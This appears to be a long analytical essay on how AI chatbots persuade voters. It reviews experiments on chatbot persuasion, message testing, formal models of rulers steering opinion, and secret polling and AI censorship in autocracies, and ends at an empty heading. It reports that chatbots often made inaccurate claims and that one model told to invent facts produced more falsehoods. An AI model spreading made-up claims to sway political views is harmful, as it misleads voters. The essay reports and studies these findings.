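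The chatbots' claims were often inaccurate. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of claims across the whole experiment as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

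The errors are probably a side effect of producing so many claims, not the reason the chatbots persuade. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest campaign can therefore check what its chatbot says without losing much persuasive power, but unfortunately a dishonest one has little to lose by skipping the checks. Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims a person had heard and that person's sense that their conversation partner had made things up.

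### Well-known candidates are harder to sell

Elections are a tougher test of AI persuasion than the 707 policy issues, because most people have never thought much about most of those issues but have usually made up their minds about presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

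*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Kamala Harris voters 2.3 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Polskie Radio reports that these effects are roughly four times those of video advertisements in earlier American elections. In the paper's review file, one referee pointed out that a Trump supporter's move from 100 to 98 is not a meaningful concession.

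Participants' answers about how they would vote partly address this objection. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the chatbots made people 8.4 points more likely to choose Mark Carney and 9.8 points more likely to choose Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the figures were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. David Rand, a senior member of the team, suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans already knew their candidates very well, whereas a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. If so, chatbots would have the most influence where voters know least about their options, as in local races, primaries and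 votes on technical questions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports effects that reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs, which fits this explanation.

The chatbots also mobilized people slightly. Among Americans who were not already certain to vote, talking with a chatbot for their own candidate rather than one for the other side raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points. These are stated intentions, and people tend to overstate how likely they are to vote.

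How much of this lasted is less certain than news reports suggest. Lin and colleagues questioned the Americans again more than a month later and estimated that slightly more than a third of each person's immediate shift remained, on average. About 16 percent of participants did not take part in the follow-up. If all of them had reverted to their original views, about a quarter of the effect would remain. A more direct test, comparing the two groups' average answers at the later date, gave estimates of a similar size, but the sample was too small to distinguish most of them from zero. The clearest exception was the share intending to vote for Harris, which was still 3 points higher among those who had heard the case for her, while the corresponding difference for Trump had vanished.

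### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

Chatbots matter politically only if they persuade people better or more cheaply than campaigns' existing methods. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did about as well as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported a different result after testing seven newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people.

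The cleanest comparison was on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favor by 13.5 percentage points. The average chatbot raised it by 20.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4 and Grok 4, the lowest, by 18.8. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from their previous study for differences between the samples. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, were tested in a second round that had no advertisement for comparison.

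A chatbot conversation in the first round typically ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it took far more of the voter's time than the video. The chatbots were more persuasive per viewer, but might not have been per minute. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing GPT-4.1 to use facts made it clearly less persuasive, so how well Hackenburg's recipe works may depend on the model. No chatbot in the first round refused to argue the side it was given.

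Human experts did no better than the advertisements. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots did 4.6 points better. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did 5.9 points worse than the chatbots. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

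The chatbots' advantage appears to be speed. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the chatbots down and shortened their messages to match, the debaters were equally persuasive, at least after eight hours of coaching. It is therefore doubtful that the chatbots had found an irresistible way of arguing. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. A phone call or a doorstep conversation would limit them in much the same way, because they would have to speak at a pace people can follow.

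In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed participants again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect could still last long enough for a politician who needs a majority in a single election, if the conversations took place in the last few weeks before the vote. A politician who wants to stay popular for ten years would have to keep talking to people, and it is not known whether a fifth conversation adds anything to the first four.

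### Getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but power often depends on what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes, participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first study, participants whose chatbot had argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had discussed a non-political topic. In the second study, with new participants and different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

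The chatbots that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation, but another result supports the same conclusion. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight strategies for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Having them plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7.

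Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This is the difference between persuasion and mobilization, and it suggests that studies of opinion alone miss part of what a politician could do with a chatbot. A party with 45 percent support and low turnout among its supporters may not need to convert anybody if it can get more of them to vote.

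Signing a petition or giving away money one has just received, however, is much easier than standing in line to vote or joining a demonstration that the police may break up. In the 2026 contest between chatbots and human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a chatbot gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

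### Paid participants and unpaid voters

Everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, whereas voters can simply delete a campaign's message. A campaign has to reach voters before it can convince them, and the experiments mostly measure how well messages convince people who receive them.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot about immigration. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the chatbot. About five weeks later, support for the policy was still 5 points higher, which is one additional supporter for every 20 conversations, or $74 per supporter. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website where they take surveys for pay, lowered the cost to $48 per supporter. As their example of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used YouTube video advertisements,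 which cost 5 cents per viewing. They assumed that such an advertisement has only 1 percent of the effect it has in a survey, because people outside surveys hardly pay attention. The resulting effect of 0.05 points means one additional supporter per 2,000 viewings, or $100 per supporter.

At those prices, 100,000 votes would cost $4.8 million to $7.4 million with chatbots and $10 million with advertisements. Either would be cheap for an American presidential campaign, which can spend hundreds of millions. But nobody could buy that many votes with these chatbots, because it would take two million conversations. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an advertisement that offered a dollar for a conversation, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, about 226 million people, nearly nine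 in ten American adults, would have to see the advertisement. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching half of all adults would yield 57,000 votes.

The comparison also depends heavily on assumptions about how people behave outside a survey. The 1 percent for advertisements was the lowest of 12 experts' guesses, and the median guess was 14 percent. For chatbots, the researchers assumed the full survey effect. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its last row replaces the effect on immigration policy with the effect Lin and colleagues found on voting for president. About 1 percentage point of the voting effect seems to have lasted a month.

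| Method and assumption | Cost per persuaded person | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $48 | $4.8 million |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $74 | $7.4 million |
| YouTube advertisement, 1 percent of survey effect | $100 | $10 million |
| YouTube advertisement, 14 percent of survey effect | $7 | $0.7 million |
| Chatbot, vote for president | about $240 to $370 | $24 million to $37 million |

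If the typical expert is right, advertisements are much cheaper than chatbots. Newer models should lower the cost of chatbots, since the immediate effect on the same immigration question rose from 13 points in the earlier study to about 20 in 2026. If the same share of the effect lasts, the cost would fall from $48 to about $31, still well above the $7 for advertisements.

### The sceptics and the 2026 campaigns

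Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation and are among the leading sceptics about AI persuasion, argue that mass persuasion has always been hard because people pay little attention to politics, hold settled views and hear from both sides. They argue that producing more or better messages removes none of these obstacles. Evidence from earlier campaigns supports them. Vargiu and Nai note that, on a realistic estimate, political advertising shifts vote choice by less than 1 percentage point. Lin's chatbots were effective for both candidates, so much of their effect would presumably cancel out if both parties used them.

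The newer studies partly answer the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues can reasonably say that the change of mind was real, because people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to repeat it ten months later. But an effect of 1.9 points is small, and they agree with the sceptics that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their best answer to the problem of getting people's attention is that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The sceptics seem right about a campaign that has to pay for every conversation, but their argument applies less clearly to a company or government whose chatbot people already use.

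In the 2026 American campaigns, most attempts to start conversations with voters failed. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told Javaid that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred messages, close to the rate on Meta. If one conversation in a hundred won a lasting vote, as in the presidential experiment, the firm would have gained its clients 200 to 300 votes. Even at the higher rate of one in 20, it would have gained them 1,000 to 1,500, spread over several races.

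Such numbers could decide a close local election, and they may grow. Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Santalucia says some voters talk with Vector Political's chatbot for hours. But people who answer a campaign's texts are probably more interested in politics than most, and many may already support the campaign, so these chatbots may raise turnout more than they change minds. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that texts can still raise turnout, but she doubts that campaigns should use AI to rescue a channel people already hate.

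All these figures come from companies with something to sell, and they count conversations rather than votes. In Wisconsin, Taylor won after the chatbot texted undecided voters on her behalf, but she might have won without it. Her allies could have measured the chatbot's effect by texting a random half of those voters and comparing the two halves afterwards. American voter files record who voted, though not for whom, so a campaign could measure the effect on turnout quite cheaply. It would have to survey people to learn whether any had changed their minds.

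## Measuring and persuading together

Taylor's allies could have used the same kind of experiment to improve their message. They could have sent 20 different texts to 20 random groups of voters, seen which text worked best, and sent that one to everybody else. A campaign or government that works this way then measures opinion again, drafts a new batch of messages, and repeats the process.

### The arithmetic of testing

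Suppose a government wants people to accept a new water charge, and its messages raise support by 2 percentage points on average. Suppose also that their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two-thirds of the messages raise support by 1 to 3 points. If the government could pick out the best message, it would raise support by about 3.9 points with 20 drafts and about 5.2 points with 1,000.

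Tests are noisy, however. If 1,000 people see each message and then say whether they support the charge, chance typically shifts each result by 1.6 points (50/√1,000). The messages themselves typically differ from their average by only 1 point, so the winner will be partly good and partly lucky. The expected gain over an average message is

gain with perfect tests × s/√(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the typical chance error. With s = 1 and e = 1.6, the fraction is 0.53. The table gives the gain in percentage points for tests of different sizes.

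| People who see each message | Best of 20 messages | Best of 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Perfect test | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Language models can draft messages at almost no cost, but testing more drafts helps little without more participants. With 20,000 participants, a government gains 1.0 point by testing 20 messages on 1,000 people each, but only 0.3 points by testing 1,000 messages on 20 people each. Testing 1,000 messages on 1,000 people each takes a million participants, and few organizations can reach that many people quickly. Andhra Pradesh's call center could in principle reach them in a day if nearly everyone answered.

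Noise also makes the winning message look better than it is. In the test of 20 messages on 1,000 people each, the winner would appear to beat the average by about 3.5 points, although its real advantage is 1.0. A careful government would test the winner again on new people before relying on it.

### What campaigns' own experiments found

Real messages seem to vary about as much as those in this example, or less. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which the testing company Swayable showed 617 video advertisements to about 500,000 people for Democratic or left-leaning American campaigns. Several of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the paper covers every experiment of this kind that the company ran for those campaigns, so nobody could leave out the failures.

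Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The average advertisement moved the rating by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The advertisements' true effects varied within each group, with standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first standard deviation, which the article's text gave as 1.5. In the presidential race, even using a perfect test to choose the best of 20 advertisements would have gained only about 0.6 points over an average one.

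Campaigns could save the cost of testing if they knew what makes an advertisement persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. A feature predicted success consistently across elections in only one of 39 comparisons. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't consistently win votes, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. What worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. Campaigns therefore can't rely on results from past elections, which gives an advantage to those that can afford to keep testing.

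Hewitt and colleagues estimated this advantage with a simulation of a Senate race. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, a test participant costs $2.50, and untested advertising wins a vote for every $200. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 without testing and about 15,200 more with it. The richer campaign has five times the money but gains almost ten times as many votes from testing, because it can test more advertisements and then show the one that tests best to more people.

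These figures assume that an advertisement that does 50 percent better in a survey also does 50 percent better on television. Hewitt and colleagues say they know of no test of this assumption. The survey effects are roughly 100 times as large as effects in the field, so the ranking of advertisements could easily change. But when they reanalyzed other researchers' tests of policy advertisements, the advertisements that did better at first also tended to do better six months later.

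Testing is already common. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. The company says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. If both sides tested equally well, the effects would largely cancel out, so testing would concentrate power only if one side could do far more of it.

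### Testing messages on simulated people

Simulated respondents could replace the $2.50 participants. The gain would then be the gain from a perfect test multiplied by the correlation between the simulation's scores and the real effects. With a correlation of 0.3, picking the best of 1,000 messages would gain about 1.0 point, as much as testing 20 messages on 20,000 real people. A campaign could therefore use even a poor simulation to filter messages before testing the most promising ones on humans.

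Current simulations may not reach even 0.3. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people, who reported their belief after each message. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed it substantially early on, then went partway back. Ordinary language models playing the listener did not reproduce these patterns, and one was too easily swayed by a deliberately naive persuader. A simulation that tracked a network of related beliefs was judged far more humanlike, though the judge was another language model.

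Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulated listener changed which persuader performed best. A campaign that uses an inaccurate simulation to choose among 1,000 drafts may therefore pick the message that benefits most from the simulation's errors.

### Choosing a policy and choosing words for it

A government that learns from a poll that 60 percent of people oppose a water charge can drop the charge or look for words that make it more popular. *Politicians Don't Pander*, by the political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro, calls the search for such words "crafted talk". It argues that American politicians were using polls less to decide policy than to sell policies that they and their supporters already wanted. This would let politicians enact those policies without losing votes at the next election.

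Their main example is President Bill Clinton's health care plan of 1993 and 1994. Jacobs and Shapiro say that ideology, personal preferences and the demands of allies shaped the plan, and that the White House used polls to work out how to present it. They found the same pattern when Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich tried to cut social programs in 1995. Republican pollster Frank Luntz and Clinton's pollster Dick Morris said openly that politicians use polls to change the argument for a program rather than the program itself.

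Research on private presidential polls supports the same conclusion. Jacobs and Shapiro, in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, describe a mild case from 1960, when John F. Kennedy's campaign used private polls to find popular issues that would also improve his image. Druckman and Jacobs, in *Who Governs?*, used the archives of Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan to argue that presidents largely ignore most citizens' policy views in favor of the affluent and well connected. According to MinnPost's (2015) summary of their argument, as polling became more pervasive, presidents used it more to manipulate opinion.

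In *Segmented Representation*, Druckman and Jacobs (2007) compared Reagan's private polls with his public statements. His positions reflected the views of high earners, independents, Baptists and born-again Protestants, and conservative Republicans. This doesn't prove the polls changed his positions, since he may have agreed with these groups anyway. But it suggests that a leader can use private polls to learn which groups to please, which may be more useful than knowing what the majority wants.

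The evidence that politicians attempt crafted talk is much stronger than the evidence that it works. Support for Clinton's plan fell by about 20 points in less than a year, and Congress never passed it. *Do politicians pander?* (2000), a reply in the journal *Critical Review*, objects that in such cases public opinion constrains politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro claim. The objection seems right about the outcome. Jacobs and Shapiro themselves say that politicians overestimate what words can do, and that crafted talk works better against a new policy than for one, because opponents only have to make people uncertain. With better testing, Clinton's staff might have learned early that no wording would win enough support.

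### A model of cheap persuasion

If persuasion became much cheaper, leaders might succeed where Clinton failed. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out what they would then want the public to think.

In the model, a ruler faces a choice between policy 0 and policy 1 in each period. A share p of the public supports policy 1. The majority's choice becomes law, and the ruler decides if the public splits evenly. The ruler's preferred policy can change between periods as circumstances change, and getting it is worth H. Changing support by x costs c(x), which is convex, so changing twice as many minds costs more than twice as much.

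The ruler's reach, Δ, is the largest change worth paying for:

c(Δ) = H

If there is no future to consider, a ruler who already has a majority does nothing. A ruler who lacks one but is within Δ of an even split pays to bring support to exactly 50 percent, since any further change would waste money. A ruler further away than Δ gives up.

For example, let c(x) = kx² and H = 1, so that Δ = 1/√k. With k = 25, the reach is 20 points, and the ruler can win from 35 percent support but not from 25. With k = 4, the reach is 50 points, enough to win from any starting point, so the majority rule no longer constrains the ruler even though it is still in force. Because the reach is proportional to 1/√k, costs have to fall by three-quarters for it to double.

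Campaigns today are far below a reach of 20 points. The $5 million campaign in Hewitt's simulation gains about 40,000 votes, or 1.3 percent of the vote in a state with 3 million voters. A government with years to work and control of the main broadcasters could presumably do better than a Senate candidate.

### Why a single ruler wants an even split

A ruler who expects to want a different policy later has a reason to keep the public evenly divided. Suppose k = 25, 65 percent of people support policy 1, and the ruler wants policy 1 today but has an even chance of wanting policy 0 tomorrow. Lowering support from 65 to 50 percent tomorrow would cost 25 × 0.15² = 0.56, so the expected cost of doing nothing today is 0.28. Lowering support to 60 percent today would cost 0.06, and lowering it the remaining 10 points tomorrow would cost 0.25, or 0.125 on average. The total expected cost is then 0.19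 instead of 0.28, so the ruler weakens support for policy 1 even while favoring it.

Kunievsky proves that a single ruler in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, however long the game lasts, and that cheaper persuasion brings opinion there faster. The paper calls this a "polarization pull", but polarization here means only that the two sides are close to equal in size. The ruler wants a public that is easy to tip, which doesn't require hostility between the sides. The model treats two camps that hate each other the same as two camps that hardly care, although in reality people who hardly care would be easier to move.

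### Why two rivals may want agreement

A ruling group's incentives change if a rival will govern next. Kunievsky supposes that two groups take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public is then dangerous for the group in power, because its rival can win a majority just as easily.

With k = 25, suppose 60 percent support policy 1 and today's ruler wants it. If the ruler does nothing, they get their policy today, worth 1, but the rival gets its own way tomorrow. If the ruler spends 0.25 to raise support to 70 percent, the rival would have to spend 1 to overturn the majority, which is as much as it would gain, so it leaves opinion alone and policy 1 stays in place. There is an even chance that today's ruler will still want policy 1 tomorrow, which is worth 0.5. The total is 1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25, so building broad agreement is better than doing nothing. Kunievsky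 calls such a position a "semi-lock" because it constrains whoever governs next, whatever they come to want.

When persuasion is very cheap, this defense is no longer worthwhile and competition stops protecting agreement. With k = 4, the rival can overturn any majority short of unanimity, and raising support from 60 to 100 percent would cost 0.64, more than the 0.5 it would gain. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions for long games, rivals with low persuasion costs both push the public toward an even split, as a single ruler does.

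The model covers control of policy, not keeping office. The single ruler never faces an election, and the two rivals swap places automatically. A real incumbent who could lose office would want a comfortable majority for themselves, even if they preferred the public to be divided on everything else. The model also does not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, or address whether agreement that a ruler has manufactured gives any right to rule.

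### Testing the model's assumptions

In the model, the public decides one issue at a time, but a real government wants many things from people with limited attention. If the cost depends on the total change in opinion across four issues, each worth 1 to the ruler, the reach x on each issue satisfies 25 × (4x)² = 4, so it falls from 20 points to 10. Some opinions are also much harder to change than others. Jacobs and Shapiro argue that politicians can sometimes shift views of a specific proposal, but seldom the values behind support for programs such as Social Security.

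The model also leaves out opposing messages, since the rival waits for its turn and there are no journalists or protesters. According to Jacobs and Shapiro, politicians' messages in the 1990s often provoked competing ones from opponents and the press. A ruler who pays to raise support from 35 to 50 percent may therefore see it fall to 45 before the vote. Censorship, like a better chatbot, would help such a ruler by making it cheaper to change opinions.

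The ruler's preference for an even split also depends on persuasion lasting. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the chatbots' effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect faded that fast between the two periods in the example above, the ruler would lower support by only about 1 point today instead of 5. It would make more sense to wait and persuade people just before each decision.

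The ruler in the model also knows exactly what the public thinks. With a poll accurate to within 3 points, a cautious ruler would aim for 53 percent support instead of 50. With k = 25, they would then need to start with at least 33 percent to win, instead of 30. Fear causes much larger errors. If a third of the dissatisfied hide their views, a poll showing 50 percent support means that true support is only 25 percent. Keeping the public evenly divided is risky for a ruler who can't measure opinion precisely, so a ruler needs good measurement to make full use of cheap persuasion.

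Finally, people in the model never learn that the ruler is steering them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling people they were talking with an AI made no difference, but people might react differently if they learned that the government had tested a thousand ways to change their minds. Jacobs and Shapiro blame public distrust of major reforms on politicians' staged messages, together with press coverage of the motives behind them. If distrust builds up this way, each campaign makes the next one more expensive, so a ruler has good reason to keep the testing secret.

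## Secret polls, faked opinion and published figures

A ruler who tests messages in secret still needs honest answers, and people who fear him have good reason not to give them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), using the Roman emperor Nero as an example. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did, but because he could command applause, he couldn't know whether he would have received it anyway. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for lyre playing, guests at dinner begged him to sing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

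Wintrobe inferred that a ruler becomes less secure as people fear him more, because he knows less about what they think. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that his party had assembled, expecting cheers. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

But repression also helps a ruler, because a large security force can stop a revolt early. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, weigh the two effects in a mathematical model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. If everyone at first puts the chance that he is popular at p, then after hearing cheers they put it at

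p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler can always stay in power by calling out his security forces. Without them, an unpopular ruler loses power if the opposition rises. For illustration, suppose p is 0.4 and the opposition rises if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular. Staying in power is worth 1 to him, but calling out the forces reduces that to 0.4 in a moderately repressive regime and 0.9 in a harsh one, where the forces are already on the payroll.

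| Regime | q | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | 77% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 53% | The ruler gambles on the cheers, and the opposition rises |
| Harsh | 0.95 | 41% | The ruler calls out the forces, needed or not |

With a secret, accurate poll, the moderate ruler would not need to gamble. He could call out the forces only when he was unpopular, which would be worth 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.4 = 0.72 to him, compared with 0.53 for gambling.

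Gehlbach and colleagues show that partly rigged elections can also help a ruler. With these numbers, he could steal almost half of the elections he would otherwise lose, and a victory would still be convincing enough to keep the opposition at home. His chance of survival would rise from 53 to 75 percent. But he must run a real risk of losing the vote, or of getting a bad result in a published poll, because nobody learns anything from a vote or poll that always favors him.

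### A revolt among ten people

Hidden opinions can also make a revolt sudden. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models people as weighing the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they believe. People lose less by joining the opposition as it grows, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already openly oppose the ruler before that person will.

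Kuran made the argument with curves in 1989 and later gave a simpler version with ten people. Let their thresholds, in percent, be

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests no matter what, so open opposition stands at 10 percent. Nobody else will join at that level, and the regime looks secure. Then the second person has a bad experience with an official, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10 percent. She joins the first protester, which raises open opposition to 20 percent and brings in the third person. That raises it to 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, although only one person's feelings have changed.

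If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the protest would have stopped at two people. A poll could hardly have distinguished these two societies, because it might have found that nine in ten people disliked the ruler in both, before and after the second person's bad experience. Even an excellent poll is therefore better at measuring discontent than at predicting when a revolt will begin.

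Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down.

In this model, a change in what people believe about one another can start a revolution, but discontent alone doesn't. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government and would keep doing so if they thought that fewer than 20 percent backed the opposition. If something, such as a published honest poll, convinces them that the figure is higher, support for the opposition grows until it is unanimous.

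### Why citizens learn more from an election than from a secret poll

Everyone learns an election result at the same time. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) explains why this matters with a model in which a ruler divides the country's income between himself and the citizens. The ruler loses power if enough citizens protest at the same time, but each protester loses something by taking part, whether or not the protest works.

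Suppose it takes 30 citizens out of 100 to unseat a ruler, and he has cheated 70. Each of the 70 knows about their own loss, but not whether the other 69 were cheated or would join a protest. Fearon proves that if citizens have only this private knowledge, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything in every equilibrium of the model.

Elections help the citizens in two ways. The result adds up what they know separately and makes the total common knowledge, so the 70 learn that they are many and that the others have learned it too. The date also helps, even if the ruler cancels the vote, because everyone who expected the election sees the same violation on the same day and can treat it as the signal to protest.

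Subtle fraud is harder to resist because it gives no such signal. The published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) shows that a ruler may still prefer to commit to fair elections if organizations can observe and announce how discontented people are. Independent pollsters could do this. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2013) treats elections purely as a public signal of the ruler's popularity, and similarly finds that citizens can act together to make leaders respect the result if they know enough about one another's preferences.

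If the ruler secretly polled the same 100 people, he would learn the figure of 70, but the citizens would learn nothing, since each respondent would know only their own answer. If he measured opinion continuously, he would also see the number growing while it was still 20. In the ten-person example, he could stop the growth just by finding the second person and giving her a job, or by arresting the first. Nobody would notice if he stopped polling, whereas they would notice a missing election.

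Citizens can benefit from secret polls too, because a ruler who learns about a food shortage early may send food. But he only has to send enough to prevent a revolt, and his polls help him estimate that amount.

### Secret polls in Russia and monitoring in China

Russia's Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, also runs opinion polls and shares most of the results only with officials. In November 2022 the news site Meduza published leaked results from one of these polls, in which 55 percent of Russians favored peace talks with Ukraine and 25 percent wanted to continue the war. Even without the leak, the public could have learned about the support for talks, because the independent Levada Center was publishing polls in which more than half of respondents also favored them.

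China's government relies heavily on what people write online. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 texts for a language model that flags politically sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and police who extort money from businesses. It is unclear who built the system, but its instructions included the phrase "public opinion work", a common official term for monitoring and steering what people say. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts whose users were working on software to watch Western social media for protests about China. The users claimed to be supplying Chinese security services.

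Chinese censorship also seems to create a gap between what the ruler knows and what citizens know about one another. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left much harsh criticism of the government online and mainly deleted posts that could help people organize. Officials could therefore read the complaints while making it harder for the people complaining to act together. Censorship has become stricter since then, so this pattern may have changed.

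### Whether fear spoils the data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will not solve dictators' problem of getting honest information and may make it worse. The software learns from what people dare to write and what officials choose to record. If both are distorted, its conclusions will be too, and a ruler may trust those conclusions more because a machine produced them.

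The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on AI for censoring Chinese social media. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and adding more data did not easily fix this. Accuracy fell further in political crises, when people suddenly wrote what they had been keeping to themselves. A ruler most needs to know what people think at these times. Yang also found that material from freer countries improved the AI, so a dictatorship can partly make up for the effects of its own censorship by using what people write in those countries.

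A ruler can still detect falling support from a distorted figure if the share of dissatisfied citizens who pretend to be satisfied stays the same. In the earlier example, 60 percent of citizens are satisfied, a third of the others pretend to be, and the dashboard shows 73 percent. If true satisfaction falls to 45 percent, the dashboard falls to 63, a drop of 10 points instead of 15. But if the ruler has also arrested some critics and half of the dissatisfied now pretend, the dashboard shows 72.5 percent, almost no change. A ruler who punishes dissent while measuring opinion can therefore be badly misled.

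He could also look at what people do. Someone who claims to be loyal may still move savings abroad or keep a son out of the army, and payment records and travel data show this better than survey answers do. Farrell, Newman and Wallace seem right about surveys and online text. Their argument seems weaker when a state can watch behavior, although behavior has many causes and is harder to interpret.

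### Fake answers in real polls

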